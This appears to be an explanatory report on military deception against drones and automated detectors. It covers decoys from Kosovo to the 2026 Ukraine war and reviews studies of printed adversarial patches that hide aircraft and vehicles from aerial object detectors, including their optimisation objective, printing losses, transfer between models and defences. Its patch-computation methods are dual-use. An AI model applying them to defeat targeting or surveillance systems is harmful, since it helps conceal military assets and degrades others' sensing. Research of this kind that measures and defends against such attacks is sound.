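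Haun says it was hard to tell a decoy from a real vehicle at that height, and crews often did not try. They struck whatever they found, and if it vanished when the bomb hit, it had probably been a dummy. In the terms used earlier, they had set a low threshold, because targets were rare, bombs were plentiful and a false alarm did them little harm. Bombing a dummy therefore does not prove that the pilot thought it was real. Haun is defending his own profession, but his reasoning is sound as long as the bombs are cheap.

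### Claimed kills and wrecks on the ground

*True Blue* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists four sets of figures for Yugoslav losses that were in circulation within a year of the war.

| Source of the figure | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
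| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, ordered the September review after the Yugoslav army had mocked the first claims. His analysts started from just under 2,000 crew reports of hits on mobile targets. They counted a strike as successful only if they found support for the crew's report in a second source, such as cockpit video, a satellite picture, a forward air controller's statement or evidence found on the ground. About half of the reports failed this test.

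The Independent printed the breakdown of the 181 hits that crews had claimed on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 destroyed vehicles on site and accepted another 67 hits based on several sources, for an official total of 93. Of the rest, 19 were duplicate reports, 60 were impossible to confirm and nine were strikes on decoys.

*Newsweek*'s figures came from a working draft, dated 3 August 1999, by part of the team that inspected the strike sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*. By that count, NATO had made 58 accurate strikes where it had "confirmed" 744, as Dejevsky (2000) reported in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*. So the low figures are mostly counts of wrecks, while the official ones are counts of hits that a second source supported. NATO's tank category also included self-propelled guns, which may explain part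 of the difference between its 26 wrecks and *Newsweek*'s 14 tanks.

It is harder to settle whether the missing vehicles had ever been there. Rebecca Grant, who wrote *True Blue* and had been a consultant to the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, argues that the Serbs hauled damaged vehicles away. They had about a hundred heavy transporters, and the inspectors did not start work until early July, about two weeks after the withdrawal ended. Haun's experience partly supports her. When he returned in 2010 to a village where he had hit a self-propelled gun, two local men told him that the gun had burned to the ground and that either the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away the other damaged vehicles.

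There is also evidence against her. The inspectors found none of the drag marks that towing a wrecked tank would leave. Yugoslavia's yearly arms-control declarations listed 1,025 battle tanks in 1999 and 1,016 in 2000, a drop of nine. The declarations make it unlikely that NATO destroyed anything like 93 tanks, but they do not refute the 93 hits, because damaged tanks that were later repaired would still be listed and the Yugoslav government had reasons to play down its losses. John Barry, one of the two *Newsweek* reporters, wrote in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that NATO's analysts could at first make a case for only 77 hits, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes that they had logged as repeat hits.

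The decoys that reviewers found explain little of the official gap. The nine in the tank category make up 5% of the tank claims, and across all categories the reviewers found only 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes. But a dummy of wood and sheeting leaves little behind after a bomb hits it. If all 60 unconfirmed tank claims were strikes on dummies, the share would rise to 38%. Some of the 67 accepted hits could also be dummies, because cockpit video shows the object from the same height at which the pilot saw it. An analyst watching the video is likely to repeat the pilot's mistake, so this second source gave less independent confirmation than the rule was meant to provide.

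The attack success rate of the Serbian decoys is unknown because nobody recorded how many dummies crews saw and left alone.

### Copying shape, heat and radio signals

Ukraine has a small decoy industry. The steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to the armed forces by August 2023, according to Berliner Zeitung (2026). Volunteers in Rivne run a workshop called Apate, which has made dummy mortars, satellite antennas and artillery-locating radars, according to Zona Militar. Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian volunteers have unveiled a full-scale replica of an F-16 aircraft* reported that Apate presented the replica a few weeks before the real jets were due. The replica had the braking-parachute housing found on Norwegian and Dutch F-16s. In July 2024 the head of Ukraine's air force said that Russian missiles had hit dummy fighters and dummy Patriot air-defence launchers.

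An ordinary camera records shape and colour, which wood, fabric and paint can copy. Size and proportion matter most from far away, and small details matter more as the camera gets closer.

Imitating a tank's heat takes more work. On a thermal camera, an empty plywood tank looks like plywood, because its temperature follows the air's much faster than that of forty tonnes of steel. A builder can put a heater where the engine would be, but for the decoy to look right all day, the heater would have to warm up and cool down like an engine, and the hull would have to hold the sun's warmth into the evening.

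An aircraft's radar sends out a beam and measures the echo. Three metal plates fixed at right angles to one another reflect the beam back towards its source, so a small reflector can give as strong an echo as a large vehicle. Radios and air-defence radars also transmit, and an enemy can locate them by detecting their signals. To deceive an enemy who does this, a dummy radar needs a transmitter that copies the real radar's frequency and pulse timing. Without one, the dummy can look real on camera, but a receiver overhead will detect no signal from it.

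An aerial decoy also has to move like the original, and the easiest way to achieve this is to make it fly. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* traced a Russian programme, planned in late 2022, that builds unarmed drones to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences. One Russian decoy, the Gerbera, is a simplified version of the Shahed attack drone and contains plywood and styrofoam, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*. Two Ukrainian military sources told the same outlet that their side uses decoy drones too, so that armed ones can slip past while Russian crews reload. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes how Russia has also fitted dummy air-to-air missiles to some Shaheds. Defenders will hurry to destroy these drones because they look like the most dangerous in the swarm.

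Real equipment that no longer works can make the best replica. Ukraine trains mechanics on old American F-16s that cannot fly, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) points out that these could double as decoys. Their outline is right because they are F-16s, and only small details give them away, such as sun-aged canopies, missing serial numbers and the wrong antennas on the nose.

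### The F-16 at Kanatove

On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 drone carrying a warhead flew into what looked like an F-16 at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 km behind the front. Video from its camera spread online three days later. According to Charter 97's *The AFU Tricked The Russians Into A Trap With F-16s* (2026), pro-Kremlin media announced that the drone had destroyed a fighter. Analysts who study publicly available images soon noticed that the air intake under the nose was angular, while a real F-16's is rounded, and that the wings drooped.

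Rubicon, the Russian unit responsible, called the target a mock-up for training technicians in its own post, which SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) quotes. It did not claim to have hit a real fighter. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (2026) likewise attributes that false claim to "some observers". Analysts still disagree about what the object was. One attributed it to Apate and said it was plywood. Info EDUARD, a magazine for scale modellers, noted the square intake but also a yellowed canopy, and left open whether it was a mock-up or a retired aircraft.

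A person was probably steering the drone, or at least watching its video. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video* (2026) reports that this BM-35 used Starlink, which lets an operator control it in real time. Ten days before the strike, Ukrainska Pravda's *New Russian drone operated via Starlink spotted for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian radio specialist's warning that an operator in Russia could control such drones to hit targets. The Russian site www1.ru wrote that the BM-35's operator can adjust its flight and choose a target on the way. The footage is further evidence, because the drone blew up at the end of its flight and must have sent the video to Rubicon before then. Software could still have taken over in the last seconds, but no account of the strike mentions any.

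It is unclear whether the operator was fooled. He may have believed the jet was real until colleagues looked at the recording, or he may have had doubts and attacked anyway. Rubicon had an interest in describing its target as training equipment, which has at least some military value. Those who shared the clip as proof of a kill were the most clearly fooled, though they could study the intake for as long as they liked.

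In the same month, BM-35s also hit two Ukrainian Su-27 fighters at Myrhorod, both retired airframes without engines.

### When a decoy is worth hitting

An operator with doubts can still be right to attack. If the weapon costs w, destroying the real target is worth V, and r is the chance that the object is real, then the strike pays on average when

rV > w, or r > w / V

If a fighter costs $50 million and a drone costs $50,000, to use invented round figures, a strike pays when the chance that the jet is real is greater than one in a thousand. At those prices, a drooping wing that suggests a decoy is not enough reason to call off the strike, unless the drone could reach a better target.

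The calculation is different for cheap targets. A Hornet drone costs roughly $5,000. If a truck with a machine gun on the back is worth $20,000 to the attacker, the chance that it is real must be above one in four for the attack to be worth the money. The defender can lower the chance below that by setting out more than three convincing dummies for each real truck. Dummy trucks can therefore make an attack uneconomic, while dummy jets mostly use up drones.

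The simplest way for a decoy's owner to judge it is to ask whether it cost less than the weapons the enemy spends on it. A wooden launcher easily passes this test when it draws a ballistic missile. A detailed full-size jet may not pass when a single cheap drone destroys it, though it still helps if that drone would otherwise have hit a real jet. One dummy can also draw several attacks. By Barry's account, NATO used 956 munitions in Kosovo for its 181 claimed tank hits, about five per claim. Few of the weapons used against mobile targets were laser-guided, so NATO could afford the waste. Haun warns that decoys could matter more in future wars, when air forces may depend on a limited stock of expensive guided weapons.

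### Dummy soldiers on the supply roads

On 8 November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a twelve-second video from a road in occupied Ukraine, showing three vehicles with mock gun mounts, one of them with a dummy soldier in the back. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported the same day that the vehicles imitated Russia's mobile fire teams, crews that shoot down drones with machine guns on pickup trucks. Exilenova+ added that Russian troops were digging shelters beside the roads and standing uniformed mannequins inside them.

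The roads are the supply routes on which Russian crews had been trying dazzle paint since May. Exilenova+ guessed that the dummies were meant for use against drones that recognise targets by themselves, and most of the coverage repeated this, but no Russian order or statement has confirmed it. The dummies would make just as much sense against a human drone pilot, who may well pick a different road if a gun crew seems to be posted every few hundred metres. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) stated that there was no reliable data on how well the tactic worked. Reports up to early December seem to have added none.

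If a person approves every Ukrainian strike, as Brave1 maintains, a dummy gun truck draws a drone only if the software reports it and the operator accepts it as real, whereas a striped supply truck may only have to get past the software. Suppose the software reports 80% of the dummies and the operator accepts 30% of those. Then 24% of the dummies draw an attack. If better workmanship raises the operator's acceptance rate to 90%, 72% of them do. It is therefore worth making a dummy good enough to deceive people even when the main target is software.

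Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026) reports that aircraft have also been drawn directly on the concrete of Russian airfields. This is the Serbian trick with plastic strips on a larger scale. In a blurred picture taken from straight above, a painted bomber has the right outline and position, but it casts no shadow, and from a low angle it looks like a stain. A radar would detect only flat concrete. The drawing could still fool an analyst or a detector with only one coarse satellite picture, but it would probably not work on the camera of a drone diving at it.

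### Why a good replica fools both

A detector that labels a good replica "tank" is doing what its developers trained it to do, since the replica looks like the tanks in its training pictures. A person who makes the same mistake is also using sound evidence, since nearly everything that looks like a tank is one.

Decoys transfer between people and machines, while optimised patterns may not. An optimised pattern is designed to change one model's score, and people may not respond to it at all. The builder of a decoy copies the object itself, so he does not have to know how an observer recognises it, as long as the copy includes the features that observer uses.

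The last condition limits the argument. A plywood jet has an F-16's outline but not its surface, so a network that relies mainly on surface texture could reject a replica that a person accepts. A crude silhouette could fool a network but not a person, and a dummy that gives off no heat will look wrong in a thermal image to either. The differences between observers matter less as the copy gets closer to the original. This reasoning is based on how detectors and people work, and the public record has no experiment in which both judged the same military decoys.

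Retraining also helps less against decoys than against stripes. A detector cannot learn to tell a perfect replica from a real tank in a picture, because both produce the same pixels. Engineers could train a detector to reject F-16s with square intakes, but Apate can make the intakes round. An observer who cannot tell a decoy from the real thing by looking can only judge by the share of such objects that are real, and needs other evidence to be more certain.

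### What gives a dummy away

How much any piece of evidence helps depends on how much more often it occurs with real objects than with dummies. Bayes' rule puts this into numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if real / chance of the evidence if dummy)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are three dummy gun trucks for each real one, and a drone watches one truck for an hour. Real trucks move or have people walking around them in 60% of such hours. Dummies show activity in only 2%, because somebody occasionally comes to adjust one. If the drone sees activity, the odds that the truck is real are multiplied by 30, from 1:3 to 10:1, which is a 91% chance. If it sees no activity, the chance falls from 25% to about 12%.

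Movement is good evidence that a vehicle is real because it is expensive to fake. A dummy that drives needs an engine and somebody or something to steer it, which makes it cost nearly as much as a truck. Haun's successful strike on the self-propelled gun was the only time in the war that he attacked a moving vehicle. A Predator, an early surveillance drone, had just found the column and relayed its position. Better sensors let observers learn more from movement. When Haun flew over Afghanistan in 2004 with a camera pod, he could often tell men from women on a trail by the way they walked.

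Tracks in the mud are easier to fake, and they go out of date. On 12 May 1999 Haun found a long metal barn near the village of Viti. Fresh earth banks of the kind that shelter tanks stood near it, and the tracks of heavy vehicles led from them to the barn. Intelligence had reported tanks in the village, and his squadron had attacked a similar building full of vehicles the day before. After getting permission to strike, he hit the barn with a 500-pound bomb, and two Turkish F-16s followed. Eleven years later the family who owned the farm told him that all his clues had been correct. The tanks had been in the barn, but they had left the day before the strike, and the bombs had destroyed a tractor and a car and killed the family's 60 sheep.

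Nobody had staged anything at Viti, but a deceiver could get the same result by moving the tanks and leaving the tracks. In a similar case described by Cole, the Serbs knew that about 12 hours passed between the visit of a lone reconnaissance plane and the air strike, and they used the time to swap the real unit for dummies. The analysts who studied the photographs were right about what was there in the morning. Haun found that intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike.

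Software should be the better observer where the evidence builds up slowly. It can compare today's picture of a road with those of the past week and list every truck that has not moved even a metre. It can also record how hundreds of objects warm in the morning and cool at night, a task so tedious that an analyst would become careless. But this requires a system built to compare pictures over time. A detector that scores each picture separately does not use the earlier ones, so it is as likely to mistake a dummy for a real weapon on the seventh day as on the first.

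People are better than machines at noticing oddities that nobody listed in advance. The analysts who exposed the dummy F-16 saw in the drone's footage that the aircraft's intake was the wrong shape. Others pointed out that Ukraine does not leave its fighters in the open, and that no fighters had been at Kanatove for a long time. But they could replay the footage and discuss it, while the drone's operator had to judge the target during the approach. An operator who repeatedly hits dummies may also begin to dismiss real targets.

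A dummy can sometimes hint that real equipment is nearby. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described Russian dummy weapons that stood in plain view near much better concealed real equipment. A detector that scores each object separately will report the visible launcher, but a suspicious operator may wonder why the crew made so little effort to hide it and search the trees nearby.

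## Printed patches that hide aircraft and vehicles from aerial detectors

The designer of an adversarial patch starts from the detector, whereas the builder of a dummy copies a real weapon. The designer computes a pattern that lowers the detector's scores, prints it and lays it on or beside a real aircraft or vehicle. Unlike the Russian crews who striped their trucks, a patch designer can measure the effect before printing anything. Patches often prevent detection almost completely in tests on digital images, but they are usually much less effective once printed and viewed by a drone's camera.

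### Computing a pattern

Training a detector means adjusting its weights. To compute a patch, an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the patch until the outputs are wrong. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, hid cars this way, adapting a method that others had used to hide people from surveillance cameras. They looked for the patch P that makes this sum as small as possible:

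L(P) = average highest object score + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

The first term is responsible for hiding the object. YOLOv3, the detector they attacked, gives each candidate box an objectness score, which is its estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. If the highest score in an image is below the threshold, the detector returns no detections.

The average covers hundreds of photographs and many random changes to the patch. In each round, the program pastes the current patch onto the cars in a photograph, resizes it slightly, rotates it by up to 20° either way, and varies its brightness, contrast and noise. It then runs the detector and adjusts the patch's pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the highest score. Without the random changes, the patch could end up working only in one position and one light.

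NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled patch scores higher than one with broad areas of uniform colour. The weights δ and γ set how much printability and smoothness count relative to hiding the object.

Some smoothing makes a patch more effective as well as easier to print. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed strips to lay around a car, using seven values of γ. In digital tests, the strips cut the cars' objectness scores by an average of 33% with γ at 0, 81% at 1, and 47% at 40, which smoothed the strips into almost a single colour. Fine speckle probably averages out to a dull tone when a strip shrinks to a few pixels in an aerial picture,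 so it does little to fool the detector.

### Aircraft in satellite pictures

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch institute TNO, were the first to try this on aircraft seen from above. Their paper, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), attacked YOLOv2, the predecessor of YOLOv3. They computed their patches on 2,200 satellite images containing aircraft and tested them on another 850. Because aircraft in such images can point in any direction, they rotated the patches through all angles during the computation, and the finished patterns were mostly circular. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one graphics card.

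Anything that covers part of an aircraft makes it harder to recognise, so the team compared each patch with a patch of random noise of the same size. The team measured average precision, the single-class version of the score that Stein and colleagues used. The team counted whatever the detector found in the unaltered pictures as correct, so the average precision for those pictures is 100.

| Patch | Score with random noise | Score with computed pattern |
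|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, a fifth of its width and height | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| On the aircraft, a tenth of its width and height | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Beside the aircraft, a fifth of its width and height | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The second row is the most impressive because the patch, with a tenth of the aircraft's width and height, covers only about 1% of the box around the aircraft, and nearly all of the loss came from the pattern. With the larger patch, about half of the loss came from simply covering the aircraft. Two even smaller patches worked no better than one, and a patch on the ground beside the aircraft had much less effect.

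The same pattern worked for every type of plane, so an air force could print it in bulk. But Adhikari and colleagues had only tested it by pasting it into digital images. They expected a printed patch to have a similar effect because, while computing the pattern, they had varied its size, angle, noise and contrast to imitate real recording conditions. They also noted that other researchers had used printed patches to hide people from detectors.

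### What survives printing

Du and colleagues printed their patches as 1,189 by 841 mm posters for car roofs and 3.2 m strips for the ground around a car. They photographed one scene from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and another from a drone at 60 m. In their example pictures, the detector's scores for two cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396 with roof posters, and its score for a third fell from 0.914 to 0.288 with strips around the car. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed all three.

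Woo and Lee give fuller figures for printed patches, at the same two heights and sheet sizes. They credit Du and colleagues in their table, so the figures may come from the 2021 experiment and should not count as independent confirmation of it.

In the street scene, printed roof posters reduced the average score to between 20% and 34% of its value without a poster. The digital version had reduced it to about 27%, so printing weakened the poster little, if at all. The strips had been the strongest design in the digital test, leaving about 14% of the score, but in print they left 43% on one car and 75% on another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement, while a poster on the roof always moves with the car.

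Roof posters were less effective in the car park, where they reduced the detector's score to 21%, 51% and 75% of its normal value, depending on the car and the light. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then average 0.19, 0.46 or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would usually miss the car at 0.19, often miss it at 0.46 and usually find it at 0.67.

The random controls also make the digital results less impressive. On the street scene, the optimised roof poster cut mean average precision from 56.2 to 6.0, but a poster of random colours cut it to 20.0. Nearly three quarters of the loss therefore did not depend on optimising the pattern.

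### Height and angle

A camera high above a vehicle cannot resolve the pattern on its roof. The detail that reaches the detector depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 5.6 cm per pixel, a 2 m patch is 36 pixels wide. In a widely used set of satellite images with 30 cm pixels, the same patch is about 7 pixels wide, and Du's roof poster would be roughly four pixels by three. A patch a tenth as wide as a 60 m airliner would still span 20 pixels at that resolution, which is one reason large aircraft suit this method better than cars.

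In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, tested printed patches in the Californian desert. They computed the patches against four versions of a detector called Faster R-CNN. A drone then followed a Jeep with and without the printed patches and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). The patches had cut detection to nearly zero when pasted into images, but the team described the printed ones as "entirely ineffective".

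RAND's report on the same flights, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), is less absolute. It shows pictures from 100 feet (30 m) in which the patches made detectors mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about that height, the effect disappeared, although the detectors could still find the Jeep. A patch is useless at heights where a detector can pick out a vehicle but not the pattern on it.

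Du's posters worked at 60 m, twice the height at which the Jeep's patches stopped working. The two teams used different detectors and patches, and they also computed the patches from different kinds of images. Du and colleagues used photographs of the same street and car park where they later tested the patches, while the RAND team used public collections of aerial images and then tested in a desert. Staff at an air base can photograph its parking areas from a drone and compute a patch for them, but a truck driver would need a patch that works along a whole route.

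The most careful study of height and angle so far is Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They placed 2 m decals on the flat tops of vehicles in a simulated city, where they knew the camera's exact position. Their main target was SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as vehicle or background instead of drawing boxes. They counted a decal as successful if the model found the vehicle without it but missed the vehicle when it was added.

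With the camera nearly overhead, the decal succeeded in 69% of views from 19 to 30 m, 18% from 30 to 40 m and 4% from 50 to 63 m. Averaged over all heights, it succeeded in 29% of views within 10° of vertical, 7% at 30° to 40° and none beyond 60°. These figures come from only three vehicles, not used in the optimisation, so the percentages could change a good deal with others. But the decline with height and angle is steep enough that other vehicles would very likely show it too.

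Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much harder it is to make one patch work for all vehicles. When they computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 pictures, the patches fooled the model in all 24. A single printable patch made for the whole set of training vehicles fooled it in 42% of the same pictures. An army has to print its patch before it knows where the enemy's camera will be. Pictures of vanished vehicles in research papers can therefore mislead readers who don't know how many scenes the patch had to work in.

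### Toy cars, printer colours and rain

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated flight. In 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, with and without the decal. That result is weaker than it sounds. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the highest success rate compatible with 21 failures at the usual 95% confidence level is

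1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The simulations had predicted 12.1%, which is consistent with the photographs. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one attempt, the same formula gives an upper limit of 35% for the success rate. In three more pairs, taken from closer, the decal worked once.

Printing also changes the colours. The team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed versions were on average about 46% less vivid than the colours requested. A patch limited to the printable colours was stronger than one designed in more vivid colours against three of six segmentation models, and weaker against two of four detectors. The loss was much larger when a smaller patch had to use printable colours, avoid fine detail and stay close to an ordinary-looking design, with its success rate on SegFormer-B0 falling from 4.2% to 0.1%.

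The little evidence about weather is all simulated. Woo and Lee added artificial rain, fog, snow, autumn colours and changes in brightness to their pictures. With these effects, the roof patch cut objectness scores by 64% instead of 73%. The effects also lowered the detector's mean average precision on unpatched cars from 56 to 34.

Woo and Lee conclude that including weather while computing a patch makes it weaker. They found this using objectness scores, their main measure, but the weather-trained patches were slightly stronger in every comparison when measured by mean average precision. The conclusion therefore depends on which measure matters to the attacker.

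### Detectors that the designer has never seen

Computing a patch requires the detector's weights, which an army will rarely have for an enemy's system. To be of much military use, a patch therefore has to work on detectors other than the one it was computed for. Zhang and colleagues measured how much secrecy protects a model, using small everyday pictures and attacks that changed every pixel. The model normally classified 73% of the pictures correctly. An attacker who knew everything about it reduced that to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data reduced it to 18%. However, these attacks were digital, and the model was deliberately simple.

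Earlier studies differ on whether patches made for one detector work against others. Du and colleagues cite studies in which patches made for YOLOv2 did poorly against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Adhikari and colleagues cite another in which patterns made to hide people from YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN. The 2026 decals fooled some models but did poorly against others. The table gives the share of vehicles that each model stopped detecting, first with a plain decal of the same size and then with the optimised one in printable colours.

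| Model | Did the designers use its weights? | Lost with plain decal | Lost with optimised decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | Yes | 0.1% | 12.7% |
| SegFormer-B2, a larger version | No | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepLabv3 | No | 17.3% | 76.8% |
| CLIPSeg, asked to find "a car" | No | 32.6% | 43.3% |
| RetinaNet | Yes | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| YOLOv8n | No | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The decal impaired DeepLabv3, which its designers had not used, far more than the model they had optimised it against. It had almost no effect on a larger version of that model. Shrestha and colleagues note that DeepLabv3 also behaved unusually on pictures without decals, so it may have been a poor model for this task. An attacker who could not test a patch on the enemy's system would not know which of these results to expect.

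The decal barely affected RetinaNet and YOLOv8n, which draw boxes around objects, as most military detectors presumably do. In the earlier invented example, the analyst missed 5% of trucks, and a pattern that hid 60% of the trucks carrying it soon made the detector miss more than the analyst did. A pattern that hid only 5.1%, as the decal did on RetinaNet, would barely bring the detector's miss rate up to the analyst's even if every truck carried it.

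CLIPSeg is the closest model in these tests to a vision-language model, because the user tells it in words what to look for. A plain decal made it miss a third of the cars, and the optimised one added about 11 percentage points. A more colourful version, with colours the printer could not fully reproduce, added 24. CLIPSeg dates from about 2022 and is much smaller than the vision-language models of 2026, so its weakness is little evidence of theirs. Neither of the 2026 aerial studies tested a patch on a large current model.

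In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack three steps of detection at once. Their patch lowers the detector's scores, pushes the boxes away from the person, and interferes with the step that removes overlapping boxes. They report higher success than earlier methods across several detectors, but they target pedestrians, who usually fill far more of the picture than a truck does from 60 m up.

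### Software that looks for patches

A defender can also search for the patch. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), Van Etten pasted ten existing patches, including five by Adhikari and colleagues, into satellite pictures and trained a second neural network to find them. It did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. This is the study's best-known result, and it concerns machine detection, though it could easily be mistaken for a finding about people.

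He then computed 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures, many of them partly transparent to make them harder to spot. On average, the patches lowered the vehicle detector's mean F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. The patch detector scored 0.68 on the patches. He compared this with the 0.55 for vehicles in ordinary pictures to conclude that patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide.

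The patch detector had trained on ten of the 24 patches. Its mean score on the other 14 was about 0.64, so it had generalized beyond those ten patterns. But two black-and-white patches scored only 0.13 and 0.12, and one of them lowered vehicle detection more than any other patch did. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the training examples. The Hornet's engineers had the same difficulty with a new kind of stripe.

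Zhang and colleagues tried two other defences on their simple model. First, they split the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case an attacker stole the first. Each model had less data to learn from, and its accuracy under attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Second, they scrambled the pixels in a secret way before passing them to the model. This made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20% even without an attack.

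They consider it more promising to run several detectors on the same picture at different scales, since a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. This is consistent with patches becoming less effective at greater heights, but they report no test of the method. Video offers another way to detect a patched vehicle, because it is suspicious for a vehicle to appear, vanish and reappear from frame to frame.

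Newer defences find a patch and erase it before the detector runs. Woo and Lee tested no defences themselves, but they cite a 2025 benchmark in which defences that located patches accurately did not reliably work. Shrestha and colleagues also tested none, but they suspect that their smooth, dull decals would be harder for some of these defences to find than the usual garish ones. Anyone who tests this will need a plain decal for comparison. Otherwise, they will credit the defence with undoing an effect that the optimised pattern did not cause.

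### Colours that people would notice

The patterns that work best on software are often the easiest for people to see. Van Etten's larger and less transparent patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find. Anyone who looks at the picture will notice a square of bright swirls on a grey aircraft. This matters less if people look only at what the software reports, but an army can't assume they will.

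Adhikari and colleagues tried to make a small patch less noticeable by adding a penalty for colourfulness:

colourfulness = √(σ²(rg) + σ²(yb)) + 0.3 × √(μ²(rg) + μ²(yb))

Here rg is a pixel's red value minus its green, and yb is the average of its red and green values, minus its blue. Both are zero for grey. The μ terms are averages over the patch and the σ terms measure how much the colours vary across it, so a patch scores low only if it is close to grey all over. The duller patch lowered the detector's score far less than the colourful one of the same size, and the team concluded that colour was important in fooling the detector.

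Shrestha and colleagues' work on the 2026 decals suggests that the colours need not be very vivid. They optimised patches with eight colours at different levels of vividness. In the printer's own fairly muted colours, the patch succeeded in 15.1% of cases against SegFormer-B0. Halving the vividness lowered the success rate to 10.3%, and nearly doubling it did not raise the rate above 15.1%. The choice of hues mattered more. Three random sets of eight hues, about as bright and vivid as the printer's, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

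An army that wants its patches in the greens and browns of its camouflage nets would therefore have to test those particular colours, since there is no general rule for how much the restriction weakens a patch. The effect may be small if the hues happen to suit the attack, though the team ran each set of colours only once and on one model. Woo and Lee's smoothest strips, which were almost a single colour, still cut objectness scores by 47% on the computer, against 21% for strips of random colours, which is encouraging for designers of quiet patterns.

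None of this measures whether people would overlook the patches. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, describe patches for aircraft and other large equipment as imperceptible because the optimiser had to limit how perceptible their colours were. That limit covers only colour, so an analyst might still notice a patch by its outline or because the other aircraft in the row have none. Adhikari's colourfulness formula is more closely based on human vision, since it came from a study in which people rated how colourful pictures looked, but they did not search the pictures for aircraft. Woo and Lee chose their standard value of γ partly because the patches looked less unnatural to them.

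Other designers make a patch look like something that belongs on a vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues kept theirs close to a reference design, and they cite a team that constrained an aerial patch to look like rust. Rust is a good choice because a person who sees it on a truck has no reason to think about it further. The human stealth ratings described earlier come closer to a real test, but a proper test would have people search the same aerial pictures as the detector, with some vehicles bare, some under nets and some with patches, and count how many vehicles each observer missed.

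### Why RAND prefers a net

RAND's report concludes that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. It argues that ordinary concealment is often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Hartnett and colleagues similarly think that an attack using any kind of patch should count as realistic only if the attacker has no easier alternative. For example, someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign could print a patch for it, but could also cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down.

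Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic distances a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field. They scaled up from a drone at 400 feet to aircraft at 25,000 feet that may be up to 250 km away. But a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, and so on the lens as well as the distance. A surveillance aircraft with a powerful lens can resolve as much detail from far away as a cheap drone does from close by, so a patch sized for the drone would be visible to it too. The estimate holds for a camera that sees a vehicle as a small blur, but not for every camera at 25,000 feet.

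They also argue that a moving vehicle could not stay hidden from video even if the patch worked 99% of the time. At 30 frames per second, a 1% failure rate means one detection every 3.3 seconds, which is enough for good software to follow the vehicle. But this assumes that failures are spread evenly over time. Neighbouring frames show the vehicle from almost the same angle, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Detections are more likely to come in bursts, separated by long gaps in which the vehicle can turn off the road.

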